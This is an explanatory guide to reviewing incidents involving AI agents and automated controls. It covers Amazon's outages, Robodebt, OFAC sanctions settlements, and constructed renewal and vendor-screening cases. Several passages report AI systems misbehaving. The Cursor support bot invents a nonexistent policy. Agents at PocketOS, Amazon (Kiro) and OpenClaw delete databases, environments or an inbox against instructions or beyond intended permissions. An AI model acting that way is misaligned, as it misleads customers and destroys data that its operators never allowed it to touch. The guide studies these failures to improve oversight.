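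Amazon discussed the outages at a weekly operations meeting on 10 March. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that a briefing for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one failure damaged many systems, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing, and somebody had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. In a note obtained by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, acknowledged that the company had not fully established "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI.

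Amazon published another correction, saying that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that one incident, Amazon said, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Quinn (2026), a commentator on Amazon's cloud business, mocked the company in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* for issuing two such posts in three weeks.

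Amazon's account and the briefing could both be accurate. Amazon was counting the outages of one week, whereas the deleted passage, according to Roytburg, concerned a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon also denied that AI had written the code, but the briefing referred to changes made with AI assistance, which could include a command that an engineer typed on a chatbot's advice. The deletion may also have been innocent, if somebody decided that one confirmed case did not make a trend. A company can show this later if it keeps its drafts and records who changed the finding and why.

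Some of the remaining disagreement is about facts. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied it. Canadian Occupational Safety, citing internal documents reported by several outlets, describes a 90-day programme of extra approvals, documentation and automated checks for about 335 critical systems. That programme covered critical changes in general, so it is compatible with Amazon's denial. *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary from Wharton's AI laboratory, still presents the additional senior reviews for AI-assisted changes as fact.

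Public databases of AI incidents are even less reliable on causes. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code and lists AWS among the affected services. Amazon denies both claims for the March incidents. The entry is dated a day before Amazon's reply, and the monitor draws on news articles. Ezell and colleagues point out that such databases lack activity logs and system details, so they can help count incidents but cannot establish why one happened.

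### How "user error" and "AI error" can both be true

In its March correction, Amazon wrote that the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI", and then that the engineer had followed bad advice from an AI tool. These statements are consistent only if "the cause" means whatever turned a mistake into a large outage. Amazon does describe such a cause when it admits that its systems "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have", which most of the coverage left out.

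Amazon's own account therefore includes at least four conditions that led to the outage. The wiki was out of date, the AI tool drew a wrong conclusion from it, the engineer acted on that conclusion, and nothing confined the damage. The outage would probably not have happened if either the engineer had checked the advice or the tool had given correct advice, so "user error" and "AI error" are both true. The usual test of causation, whether the outcome would have happened anyway, does not distinguish between them.

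The label "user error" leaves out people who were not there at the time, including whoever decided how much one engineer could change and whoever left the old wiki page where the tool would find it. It also suggests telling engineers to be more careful, which would change neither the limit nor the page. Amazon said it had updated its internal guidance, but a general warning would not bring the wiki up to date.

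The term "AI error" obscures the role of the same people and makes the fault look like a property of the technology. The Wharton commentary attributes the outage to a basic limitation of language models, which it says predict text without understanding consequences. Even if that is right, the limitation was also there on the days when the website worked, so a reviewer needs to find out what was different in the week of the outage.

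Reviewers can use the original wiki page to judge how much the tool contributed to the error. If the page plainly gave the wrong instruction, an engineer reading it directly might have made the same mistake, and the tool only saved some reading. If the page carried an old date or a warning that the tool left out, the tool removed the clue that would have stopped a careful reader. Amazon wrote that the tool "inferred" the advice, which suggests that the page did not state it outright. The reviewers could find out by showing the page to engineers who had not heard about the incident.

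The label also depends on who is speaking. Amazon has a commercial reason to protect the reputation of its coding tools. The employees who talked to reporters may not have been neutral either, since several said the outages had reinforced their concerns about automation that removes human oversight. These motives do not show which account is wrong, but they are a reason to write down the conditions before anyone proposes a label.

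### Cursor, PocketOS and a deleted inbox

In April 2025, users of the AI coding assistant Cursor were logged out whenever they switched devices. One wrote to customer support, and "Sam" replied that the product worked with one device per subscription "as a core security feature". *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Sam was an AI bot and that the policy did not exist. Customers cancelled their subscriptions, and the co-founder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". According to eWeek, he later explained that a security update had caused the logouts, and the company refunded affected users and began to label replies written by AI.

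Cursor had two errors with separate causes. The security update logged people out, and the bot invented a reason for it. A review that looked at only one of these errors could have left the other unfixed. In the framework's terms, the bot probably lacked information about the update and drew a conclusion without it. The new label tells customers that a machine wrote the answer, but it doesn't help the bot learn about a change that engineers made that morning.

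In 2026, an AI agent deleted a database belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cautionary cases from the English chartered accountants' institute, reports that the company was using Cursor, running on the Claude model, for system support. The deletion took nine seconds, and the founder, Jeremy Crane, watched it happen. When he asked the agent why, it replied that it had "violated every principle I was given" and quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them.

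This confession is as weak as any other account an agent gives of itself. The agent may also have confessed to breaking a rule that did not cover what it did. Git keeps track of versions of source code, so a rule about git commands, taken literally, does not forbid deleting a database. Reviewers who accepted the confession would conclude that the agent had disobeyed and would rewrite the rule in stronger words. They would do better to ask which password or key allowed the agent to delete live data, and whether the company had a copy the agent could not reach. ICAEW gives Crane's side and the agent's words, but nothing from either supplier.

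Some people accept the blame too readily. Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting. In February 2026 it began deleting her inbox anyway, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it. She blamed her own "rookie mistake" of relying on a test with a small dummy inbox. By her account, the real inbox was so large that the agent lost her original instruction. She did make a mistake, but the agent's design also kept a safety instruction in the same limited memory as thousands of emails, and her apology does not protect the next user who relies on a small test. ICAEW also retells the Kiro affair, and says the engineer let the agent work "without the requisite permissions". Amazon said the engineer had too many permissions. Reviewers who started from ICAEW's version would look for a rule that the engineer broke, when by Amazon's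 account they should look at how the company assigned permissions.

### The limits of "root cause" and "five whys"

Many companies look for the cause of an incident by asking "why?" about five times, a method associated with the carmaker Toyota. It is quick and usually gets people to look beyond the first person named. Going by Amazon's account of its outage, the first three answers would be that an engineer made a bad change, that the engineer was following an AI tool's wrong advice, and that the tool had relied on an old wiki page. Another two questions might lead to a team that had stopped maintaining the wiki.

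A colleague who cared more about the size of the outage would ask why one engineer's mistake could spread so far, and would end up at the software that limits the effect of a change. Neither would be wrong. The method allows only one answer at each step, so whoever gives the answers decides where it ends. If a manager runs the session, it will seldom end with something the manager did. Reviewers can reduce this problem by writing down and following every answer to each "why", which produces a tree with several ends.

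An error has no single root cause when several conditions were all necessary for it. Suppose a manager at a furniture shop tells an AI agent to "clear the winter range by Friday", meaning that it should take the products off the front page. The agent instead cuts every price by 90%, and customers buy all the stock. The wording was ambiguous, the agent could set any price, and new prices took effect without a second person seeing them. If removing any one of these conditions would have prevented the loss, none of them is the single root cause.

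The loss occurs only when all three conditions are present, which is one of eight possible combinations. Testing the conditions individually can therefore give results that appear to conflict. If the reviewers start from the incident and remove any one condition, the loss disappears, so each condition looks like the whole cause. If they start from a safe arrangement and add any one condition, nothing happens, so each looks harmless. The reviewers cannot sensibly call the wording 40% of the cause, because no part of the loss occurs without all three conditions. The manager, the technician who set the permissions and the person who dropped the second check can each truthfully say that the others could have prevented the loss.

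Companies that test each change separately before release can miss errors that occur only when changes are combined. OpenAI suspected that a combination of changes had made its GPT-4o model too flattering. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten changes give 1,024 combinations. Reviewers investigating an incident have an easier task, because they already know one combination that fails and can remove changes from it to find the cause.

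Removing one condition at a time can also mislead reviewers when either of two conditions is enough to cause the error. Suppose that an agent quotes an old price that appears in both its price list and its system prompt. Correcting only one of them changes nothing, so a careless reviewer who tested each in turn would conclude that neither was responsible. A replay that still produces the error therefore does not prove that the changed item was irrelevant. Reviewers have to correct both together.

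The term "root cause" has nevertheless entered official language. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI required the companies that signed it to send the authorities a root cause analysis of serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not yet described how to conduct one. A useful analysis would list the conditions that were necessary for the error, give the evidence for each, and then choose what to change based on how many different errors the change would prevent, what it would cost, and whether somebody at the company has the power to make it. In the furniture shop, a floor on discounts would have stopped this loss and many others, including those caused by human typing errors, while a better-worded instruction would have stopped only this one.

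Investigators can sensibly stop asking "why" when they reach something nobody has the power to change, but a company can abuse this rule by claiming that nobody can change its targets or staffing. Roytburg discusses Amazon's outages alongside its layoffs, which cut roughly 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. No published evidence connects the two. Amazon could check for a connection by finding out who used to maintain the outdated wiki page and whether that person still works at the company.

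## Tracing who gave the software its authority

An AI agent can pay a refund or change a price only because somebody gave it permission, using authority they got from somebody else. Reviewers can trace this chain back from the incident to find out who approved the agent's purpose, who set its limits, whose login it used and who could have stopped it. They also need to check whether each of these people still held the role when the error occurred. A permission usually lasts until somebody removes it, so the records may look complete even though the manager who gave the approval had already resigned.

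### Delegated authority

A company's power to spend money and make contracts starts with its board. The directors cannot sign everything, so they pass part of this power to the chief executive, who passes smaller parts to department heads, and so on down. Many companies record who holds which powers in a schedule, often called a delegation of authority. A spending limit lets a manager commit the company's money up to a certain amount, and a signing power lets someone bind the company to a contract. Different people can hold these powers, so a head of marketing may be able to approve $50,000 of spending but still need the legal department to sign the agreement.

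People normally cannot delegate more authority than they have. Suppose a customer service manager who may approve refunds of up to $500 sets up an agent that can pay up to $2,000. The payment system will let the agent pay $2,000, but nobody with the authority to approve that amount has done so. Reviewers should therefore compare the agent's settings with the company's schedule of delegated authority. If the settings allow more than the schedule does, somebody exceeded their authority when they configured the agent, even if it has not yet paid anyone.

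Limits that companies wrote for people may also be too loose for software. If a clerk handles 40 refunds a day, a limit of $500 per refund caps daily losses at $20,000. An agent that handles 2,000 refunds a day could pay out $1 million without breaking the same limit. In the constructed refund case, the 137 late refunds averaged only $84, so a limit on each refund would have helped little. A limit on the daily total might have helped, and reviewers should ask whether anyone considered one.

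An agent can be given new uses after someone approves it. A director may approve an agent to sort suppliers' emails, and six months later a technician may connect it to the payment system because it has been working well. The director's approval covers only the sorting, so reviewers need the date of each extension and the name of the person who agreed to it.

### Whose account the agent used

Business systems identify who did something by the account used. If an agent works through an employee's account, its actions appear under her name, and reviewers cannot tell from that record whether she or the agent approved an invoice. The agent can also do anything she can, including things nobody meant it to do. Kiro reportedly had an engineer's permissions when it deleted a live environment at Amazon. When the employee leaves, the IT department must either close the account, which stops the agent,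 or keep it open, which makes it look as if a former employee is still approving invoices.

A shared account makes a review harder. If six people and two agents use the same purchasing login, the record shows only that one of the eight acted. Reviewers can match entries to the agents' activity logs and attribute the rest to people, but only if those logs are complete.

An agent with its own account avoids both problems. Its actions appear under its own name, it has only the permissions it needs, and the company can shut it off without locking out a person. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) proposes a framework for managing such accounts. Kurtz and Krawiecka write that machine identities in companies outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1, though that count includes devices, ordinary scripts and access keys as well as AI agents. Companies have spent three decades learning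 to manage their employees' access, and Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that companies should be at least as strict with agents.

They recommend just-in-time access, in which an agent receives a permission when a task needs it and loses it when the task is finished, so nobody can steal or misuse an idle permission. They also want companies to record each handover of work from one agent to another, because otherwise the chain of authority may break there. Official standards are still at an early stage. According to Kurtz and Krawiecka, the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence began a project on the identity and authorization of AI agents in 2026, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a framework in February under which agents get more autonomy as they prove trustworthy.

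Kurtz and Krawiecka overstate what identity management could have prevented. They attribute the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which cost billions of dollars, to "a single ungoverned automated agent". The outage came from a faulty update that CrowdStrike, a security company, sent to its customers' computers, and everyone soon knew who had sent it. Better testing would have done more to prevent the outage than better identity management.

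An agent's own account also shows only which software acted, so reviewers still have to find the person who authorized it. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) follow an agent's action through seven stages, from who authorized what to how an affected person can challenge the result. They checked which stages were described clearly in 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. Forty were clear about how the agent reached its tools and 37 about how somebody could monitor it, but only six about where a person or rule could stop it, two about how to repair a mistake, and one about how to contest it. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail and could not see controls that companies keep private, so the figures describe what developers publish, not what companies do. They also warn that a record of an agent's actions may omit the version of the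 policy that allowed them, which would leave a reviewer unable to show that the agent had permission.

### A constructed case: a renewal that nobody chose

In this constructed example, a company pays $240,000 a year for business software. On 1 January the contract renews for another year at $256,800 unless the company gives notice by 2 November, 60 days earlier. An AI agent reads vendors' notices, files them and enters the dates in the contract register. The contract's owner, whose job was to decide each year whether to keep the software, left in early July.

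In October the vendor sends a reminder with the new price. The agent files it, enters the date and emails "12 renewals handled" to the purchasing team's shared mailbox. Nobody replies. The notice date passes, the contract renews, and in January a finance clerk pays the invoice because it matches the contract. The reviewers then trace who gave the agent its authority.

| Question | Record | Finding (constructed) |
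|---|---|---|
| Who approved the agent's purpose? | Project approval | The purchasing director, for filing notices and recording dates only |
| Who set its limits? | Agent's settings | A technician, who gave it no power to renew or cancel and no instruction for contracts without an owner |
| Whose credentials did it use? | Account records | The purchasing team's shared login, which seven people also use |
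| Who could have stopped the renewal? | Delegation of authority | The contract's owner, or the finance director |
| Did they still hold the role? | Staff records | The finance director did; the owner had left, and nobody had replaced him |

The agent stayed within its purpose. "Handled" could only mean that it had filed the notices, but a busy reader would assume that somebody had decided what to do about them. The shared login made this worse because the register listed the entry under the purchasing team, so anyone who checked would have thought the team had dealt with the notices.

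Nobody decided to renew the contract. The seven people who could read the mailbox may each have left the message to a colleague, and none of them had the job of answering it. The finance director had the authority to cancel but did not know that the question had come up. The clerk checked the invoice against the contract, as he should have. The company's last decision about renewal was to sign the original contract, which would renew unless the company objected.

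This also let the renewal bypass the company's spending limits, because they applied only when somebody signed a contract and the renewal didn't need a signature. The departed owner could sign contracts of up to $250,000, which covered the old price but not the new one. The finance director would have had to approve a new contract for $256,800.

The trace still leads to people. The owner's manager had given him the job of deciding on renewals, so when he left, she had to do it or reassign it. The purchasing director approved an agent whose only report went to a mailbox rather than a named person. The reviewers should also list every other contract that still has the former employee's name on it, since some notice dates may not have passed.

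### What the renewal cost

The first incident report will probably put the loss at $256,800, the price of the whole contract. Assuming that the renewal binds the company, it does have to pay that amount, but it is also getting software that its staff use. They use 55% of the seats (a seat is a licence for one user), and the company would have paid for those anyway. The avoidable loss is the cost of the other 45%:

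0.45 × $256,800 = $115,560

The company would have spent the remaining $141,240 under any sensible decision. This assumes that the vendor would have sold fewer seats at the same price each. If a smaller order had lost a volume discount and each seat had cost 10% more, the seats in use would have cost $155,364, and the avoidable loss would fall to $101,436. If the company could have bought only those seats and also talked the vendor out of the price increase, it would have paid $132,000, and the loss would rise to $124,800. The loss would equal the whole price only if the company would have cancelled the software without replacing it.

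Reviewers should count the seats that were unused before 2 November, because that is what a person making the decision would have seen. They should also ask why the seats were idle. Some may belong to seasonal staff who return in the spring, and the company would have been wrong to give those up.

### How often the owner is missing

Surveys suggest that the lack of an owner in the constructed case is not unusual, though they measure it in different ways. PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries between May and July 2026 (Markovic, 2026, *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*). When asked who owned the risks of AI in their organisations, 29% named the chief information or technology officer, 26% a dedicated AI leader and 17% the chief information security officer (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap,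 PwC Finds*).

Each company may have a clear answer of its own, so this spread does not prove that any of them is confused. But an employee who changes jobs cannot assume that the same role is in charge at the new company. Making someone responsible for AI risk in general also does not replace making someone responsible for each process, since the company in the renewal case could have had an excellent chief AI officer who did not know about the contract.

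HR Dive reports that Asana, which sells software for organising work, surveyed employees instead of leaders, 2,025 office workers in the US and the UK, in August 2025. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports that a third did not know whom to contact when a problem with AI arose. DIGIT reports that 39% of the British workers either said that nobody was responsible when an agent failed or did not know whom to blame, while 20% blamed the user, 18% the IT team and 9% whoever had created the agent. These are separate findings, because a worker may know which help desk to call and still not know who is to blame. When an incident occurs, knowing whom to contact matters more at first, because somebody has to be told before the notice date passes.

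Asana has a commercial interest in finding disorganised workplaces, but other surveys have reached similar conclusions. ITPro cites a 2025 Wharton study that found a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 8,989 people who regularly use AI, found that the use of agents in workflows had more than doubled since 2025, and concluded that oversight and accountability still lagged far behind.

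Part of the problem is that companies have not settled which work belongs to people. Asana's *State of AI at Work 2025* (2025) reports that 33% of the organisations it considers most advanced in using AI have clear agreements on how to divide tasks between people and AI, compared with 13% of the others. In the renewal case, such an agreement would have had the agent file notices and a named person make the decision.

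### Why omissions are harder to review

Unlike a wrong refund, the missed renewal left no record on 2 November, the day it became unavoidable. The agent's activity log has a correct entry from October, and the payment system has a correct payment from January.

The same records would exist if the contract's owner had stayed, looked at the price and deliberately let the contract renew. Reviewers cannot tell a choice from neglect unless somebody wrote down the choice. Memories are not much help either, because a manager who forgot about the contract can later say she meant to keep the software, and may come to believe it.

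Replaying the agent's work, which explained most of the wrong refunds, would not explain this error, because the agent would read the same notice and file it correctly every time. The seven stages that Shi and DiFranzo describe would not help much either, since they follow an action that changed something, and here the change came from the contract.

The company can solve this by recording that a decision is due. Some weeks before each notice date, the system should create an entry with the contract, the deadline and the name of the person who must choose whether to renew, reduce or cancel. If the deadline passes without an answer, the system should record that too. A blank name would also have shown, while there was still time to act, that nobody was responsible for the decision.

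Reviewers can make the same check afterward by taking every notice date from the past year and looking for a decision by someone who held the role on that day. The other 11 renewals in the agent's email are the obvious place to start, because the email described all 12 in the same words.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme left one of the fullest public records of who authorized an automated process and which decisions went undocumented. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income welfare recipients had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. When a recipient did not explain a difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and demanded repayment of any apparent overpayment. But the law based benefits on what people had earned in each fortnight, so many of the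 debts were false. The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people.

*Report* (Tasmanian Times, 2023) reproduces the overview of a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, which obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. In February 2015, officials sent ministers a proposal that warned of the need to change the law. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed it on 20 February, agreeing that officials should work on the necessary change. By 3 March, the version meant for Cabinet stated that no new law was necessary and left out the averaging. The signatures are all on file, but Cabinet approved a different description of the scheme from the one the minister had signed.

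Only a second inquiry established who had changed the description. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging. He admitted writing the misleading amendments, but prosecutors cannot use that admission in a criminal trial. The commission concluded that the remaining evidence, including nearly a million documents, would leave reasonable doubt about his involvement and state of mind.

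The anti-corruption commission found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, but made no such finding against Morrison. WSWS (2026), a socialist news site that strongly criticises this outcome, quotes a sealed chapter in which the Royal Commission found that he "failed to meet his ministerial responsibility" to see that Cabinet was properly informed. The anti-corruption commission did not accept that he should have realised the proposal was misleading. The two bodies were answering partly different questions, since a minister can fail in his duties without being corrupt, but they also disagreed about what Morrison should have noticed when he approved the scheme.

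The scheme also continued because officials did not act. In August 2018, the Department of Social Services received a draft opinion from outside lawyers that the averaging was not permissible. Nobody had the opinion finalized or acted on it, and the scheme went on for another 15 months. The government had also hired PwC to help with the scheme's problems but never took delivery of its critical report. The New Daily (2023) reports that a witness at the hearings agreed that the consultants had found "a lot of flaws".

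The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that, within three months, an agency with a draft legal opinion must either get a final version or record its decision that it doesn't need one, with reasons. The Australian Government accepted this, at least in principle. Officials can still ignore advice under this rule, but they have to record that they are doing so, which the purchasing team in the renewal case never had to do.

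## Testing the checks that should have caught it

If nobody reported an alarm, there may have been nothing to catch, or the control may have failed. Reviewers should therefore check whether the company applied the control to this kind of transaction, whether it was switched on, whether its settings could have caught the case, and whether anyone read its alarms. Each failure needs a different remedy. For example, hiring more analysts would not fix a screening program that somebody had switched off.

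### A constructed case: the vendor that scored 81

In this constructed example, a business uses an AI agent to take on new vendors. The agent reads each vendor's documents and sends the name to screening software, which compares it with lists of restricted parties. The software scores how alike the names are from 0 to 100 and raises an alert at 85 or more. If there is no alert, the agent approves the vendor. In one quarter it approves 1,150 vendors. One restricted company applies under a variant spelling that scores 81. The agent approves it, and the business pays it $64,000 before a bank notices.

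The company's procedure requires screening for every vendor, so the control existed. To check that it ran, the reviewers compare the 1,150 approvals with the software's records and find 1,150 entries. They also check which version of the list the software used, since a company added on Tuesday would not be in Monday's file. The entry for this vendor shows a comparison with the right name and a score of 81, so the software worked as somebody had configured it.

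A simple scoring method counts the characters that would have to change to turn one name into the other, and divides by the length of the longer name. Suppose the list contains an invented firm, Tervalka Trading, and the vendor applies as Terwalco Trading. Both names have 16 characters, counting the space, and three of them differ:

1 − 3/16 = 0.8125, or about 81

If the vendor had changed only two letters, the score would have been about 88 and an analyst would have looked at it. Commercial tools use more elaborate methods, but someone still has to decide which scores an analyst should review.

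### Who chose 85

Somebody at the company chose the threshold of 85, either by typing it in or by keeping the software's default. A threshold of 80 would have produced 92 more alerts that quarter. At 20 minutes each, they would have taken about 31 hours, or roughly half an hour per working day.

The reviewers should look for a record of who chose the number, what alternatives they considered and what they expected the software to miss. In the constructed case, the settings history shows the installation date and an administrator's login, but no reason for the choice. Nobody can tell whether the company weighed 31 hours of work against the risk or never thought about it.

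The reviewers should not conclude that 80 was the right setting, because they are suggesting it only after seeing the score of 81. A cautious manager might have chosen 82 and missed the same vendor, and the next variant might score 78. Most of the 92 extra alerts would have been false, so an analyst might have cleared 60 innocent vendors before reaching the guilty one.

A fairer test leaves out this vendor. The reviewers take names from the restricted list, alter them in the ways names change in practice (another transliteration, a missing suffix, words in a different order) and count how many the software misses at each threshold. Suppose it misses 40 of 200 altered names at 85 and 12 at 80. Its recall, the share of true matches it catches, is then 80% at the higher threshold and 94% at the lower. A manager could still reasonably prefer 85, but would have to accept in writing that one altered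 name in five would get through.

The closest real parallel concerns software that monitors customers' transactions for signs of money laundering, not software that compares names. In October 2026, US agencies imposed penalties of more than $1.21 billion on Bank of America. Legal 500's article *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) reports that the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) found the bank's management had focused on resourcing instead of fixing the problem. When the bank finally lowered its thresholds, it projected twice as many investigations and a need for roughly 750 more staff. It had described an earlier adjustment, in 2021, in terms of "case load reduction". For most of the period, it had no objective limit on how many suspicious cases its software could miss. The bank admitted the facts set out in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money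 Penalty* (2026).

A company can reasonably consider staffing when it sets an alert threshold, because alerts that nobody has time to read don't protect anyone. But if it chooses a threshold to suit the number of analysts it has, it should record that, so that a senior manager can decide whether to hire more.

### Apple and the missing full stops

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, administers American sanctions. It publishes the Specially Designated Nationals list, which names people and companies that Americans generally may not do business with. Its settlements with companies that did so anyway describe in unusual detail why controls failed.

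On 24 February 2015, OFAC sanctioned SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian software company that sold apps through Apple's App Store, and its majority owner, Savo Stjepanovic. Apple screened its app developers against the new names the same day and found no match. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple said its tool had failed to match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on OFAC's list. The letters "d.o.o." are a standard Slovenian suffix for a limited company, like "Ltd".

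Apple mentioned upper and lower case in its explanation, but OFAC's release gives the list entry in capitals, as "SIS D.O.O.", so the full stops may have mattered more. Under the simple method above, three added full stops in a ten-character name would reduce the score to 70, so even a threshold of 80 would have missed an obvious match. Apple's tool may have worked differently, but lowering a threshold is a poor way to deal with punctuation. Apple reconfigured the tool to allow for differences in spelling and capitals and for each country's company suffixes, and began reviewing the tool's logic every year.

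Apple also had other evidence that it didn't use. The address in its records matched the one OFAC had published. It had Stjepanovic's full name, but as an "account administrator", and it screened only people listed as "developers". SIS transferred some of its apps to a company founded days after the sanctions and the rest to another firm, and Apple did no further screening. After improving its tool, Apple identified SIS in February 2017 and stopped payments on the account, but it kept paying the company founded after the sanctions for months. In all, it made 47 payments connected with the blocked apps.

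In the hypothetical vendor case, the reviewers should also ask what else the company knew. If the vendor gave the same address or registration number as the restricted firm, the company could have caught the error without changing the threshold.

### Controls that were off, out of date or ignored

TradeStation, an online broker in Florida, had two barriers to stop customers from trading while in sanctioned places. Both failed for users of its mobile app (OFAC, 2026). New software in 2018 made one barrier check the location of TradeStation's own server in the United States instead of the customer's. In June 2021, an employee switched off the other to install an update and forgot to switch it on again. For nearly a year, customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea could trade on the app, and they made 481 trades.

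TradeStation had a tool that tested its barriers by simulating visits from sanctioned places, but its internet and cloud providers were blocking the simulated visits before they reached those barriers. A tester who saw only that a visit had failed could not tell which company had stopped it. TradeStation stopped using the tool in November 2021 and did not replace it. It also subscribed to a daily email about blocked attempts, but the subscription lapsed that autumn, and the compliance staff did nothing about the missing emails for more than eight months. OFAC considered the missing emails themselves a warning sign.

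A daily message reporting how many names the software checked, even when it found no matches, would make this kind of failure easier to notice. Staff can also enter a fictitious vendor with a name from the restricted list. If no alert appears, the control isn't working, whatever its settings.

Interactive Brokers, a US broker, had no sanctions check on one automated process. OFAC (2025) found that when a customer's collateral fell too low, the system usually sold the customer's investments automatically, without checking whether sanctions restricted trading in them. It processed 29 prohibited sales this way. Reviewers need to ask whether the specific process had a check, because the broker could truthfully have said that it screened for sanctions.

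In two other incidents at the same broker, the screen flagged sanctioned customers but staff failed to act on the alerts properly. In September 2018 it flagged a customer sanctioned over Venezuela, and staff wrongly marked the alert as a false positive. In June 2019 it flagged a customer sanctioned over Syria, and the broker transferred about $339,000 for him before blocking the account more than a month later. OFAC blamed a shortage of staff and the lack of a clear procedure for deciding which alerts were urgent.

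Bank of America had a similar problem with priorities. The details come from Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026), a specialist blog's summary of the sanctions part of the October case. The bank's software ranked alerts as low or medium priority even when a customer's name and date of birth exactly matched those of a sanctioned person. Another rule automatically released any alert that matched the exact criteria of one an analyst had already cleared. This saves a lot of work if the analyst was right, but if the analyst was wrong, it lets through every later payment of the same kind. Some payments to blocked banks got through this way.

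The bank also screened against an out-of-date list for five weeks in 2023 because of an error at the company that supplied it. The software ran every day and showed no sign of a fault. Bank of America discovered the problem about a month after another bank blocked one of the payments.

A small company can fail in the same ways with much simpler tools. Pegasus, a California freight forwarder with about a dozen employees, had told its staff to compare names, addresses and other details with OFAC's list. It still arranged shipment of a machine from a sanctioned Chinese supplier, because of what Mr. Sanctions' *Pegasus Worldwide Logistics Settles with OFAC for $175,015* (2026) describes as serious gaps in its review and compliance programme.

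### Strict liability and the size of the penalty

US sanctions law imposes strict liability in civil cases, so a company can owe a penalty for a violation it didn't know about or intend. Friling Law's *OFAC Enforcement* (2026) explains that criminal liability requires more, including wilfulness under the main sanctions statute. A company that paid a sanctioned vendor can't escape civil liability by showing that its screening software missed the name. The quality of its controls mainly affects the size of the penalty.

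OFAC starts with a base penalty. In a case that is not "egregious", the base is half the value of the transactions if the company reported the violation voluntarily, or a fixed amount from a schedule if it did not. OFAC then adjusts the base for aggravating factors, such as carelessness or a large company's experience, and mitigating ones, such as cooperation and repairs to the compliance programme. The last column of the table shows what was left of the base penalty after those adjustments.

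| Company | Reported voluntarily? | Base penalty | Settlement | Share of base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple (2019) | Yes | $576,434 | $466,912 | 81% |
| Interactive Brokers (2025) | Yes | $60,130,059 | $11,832,136 | 20% |
| TradeStation (2026) | Yes | $2,221,322 | $1,110,661 | 50% |
| IMG Academy (2026) | No | $1,720,000 | $1,720,000 | 100% |
| Bank of America (2026) | Mostly not | $11,662,930 | $11,662,930 | 100% |

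IMG Academy, a Florida school and sports training centre, took tuition and other payments from two people with ties to a sanctioned drug cartel. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026), OFAC decided that the aggravating and mitigating factors offset each other.

Interactive Brokers received the largest reduction although its deficiencies had lasted at least eight years. It had looked for its own violations, often without OFAC asking, and told OFAC that it had spent more than $10 million on repairs. Bank of America gave OFAC incomplete answers, sometimes over long periods, and received no reduction. A company's response after discovering a failure therefore seems to matter at least as much as the quality of its earlier controls. But there are only five cases, and OFAC doesn't publish the weight it gives each factor. *The State of OFAC Sanctions Enforcement in 2025-26* (Carey,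 Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) counts only 14 enforcement actions in 2025, so these settlements cannot show how often screening fails at companies in general.

Leaving a known defect in place is particularly costly. In an earlier case, Bank of America's screening tool could not identify some people with multi-part surnames. At least one compliance official knew this by October 2006, but the bank did not fix it until February 2009. OFAC called this reckless disregard and classed the 79 transactions of that period as egregious. It also accused Apple of reckless disregard, but did not class that case as egregious. When a post-incident review reports a badly chosen threshold, the company likewise knows about a defect, so someone needs to correct the setting or record why it was left unchanged soon after the report arrives.

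If the restriction in the constructed vendor case is a US sanction, and OFAC treats the company's report as voluntary and the case as non-egregious, the base penalty for the $64,000 would be $32,000. The report may not count as voluntary, however, because it generally doesn't if a bank blocked the payment and had to notify OFAC itself.

### When one agent proposes, checks and records

Segregation of duties means dividing a transaction among several people so that no one person can make an error or commit fraud and then hide it. In purchasing, one employee might propose a vendor, another check it and a third enter it in the payment records. Colleagues may then notice a careless mistake, and a dishonest employee would need an accomplice.

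The onboarding agent in the constructed example does most of this alone. It reads the vendor's documents, sends the name for screening, interprets the result and records the approval. Suppose a certificate is faint and the agent reads "Tervalka" as "Fernalka". The software screens Fernalka and finds nothing, and the agent records that the vendor passed. The vendor's file and the screening record match only because the agent supplied the name for both.

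Splitting the work among three agents with separate accounts makes it clearer which agent did what, but may not catch the error. Suppose two agents each misread one certificate in 20. If their errors are unrelated, both will misread the same certificate about once in 400, or about three times among 1,150 vendors. If they run on the same model, they may misread the same faint certificates, and the number could be as high as 58. A better second check takes the name from another source, such as the official company register or the bank account holder, and uses software that the agent cannot influence.

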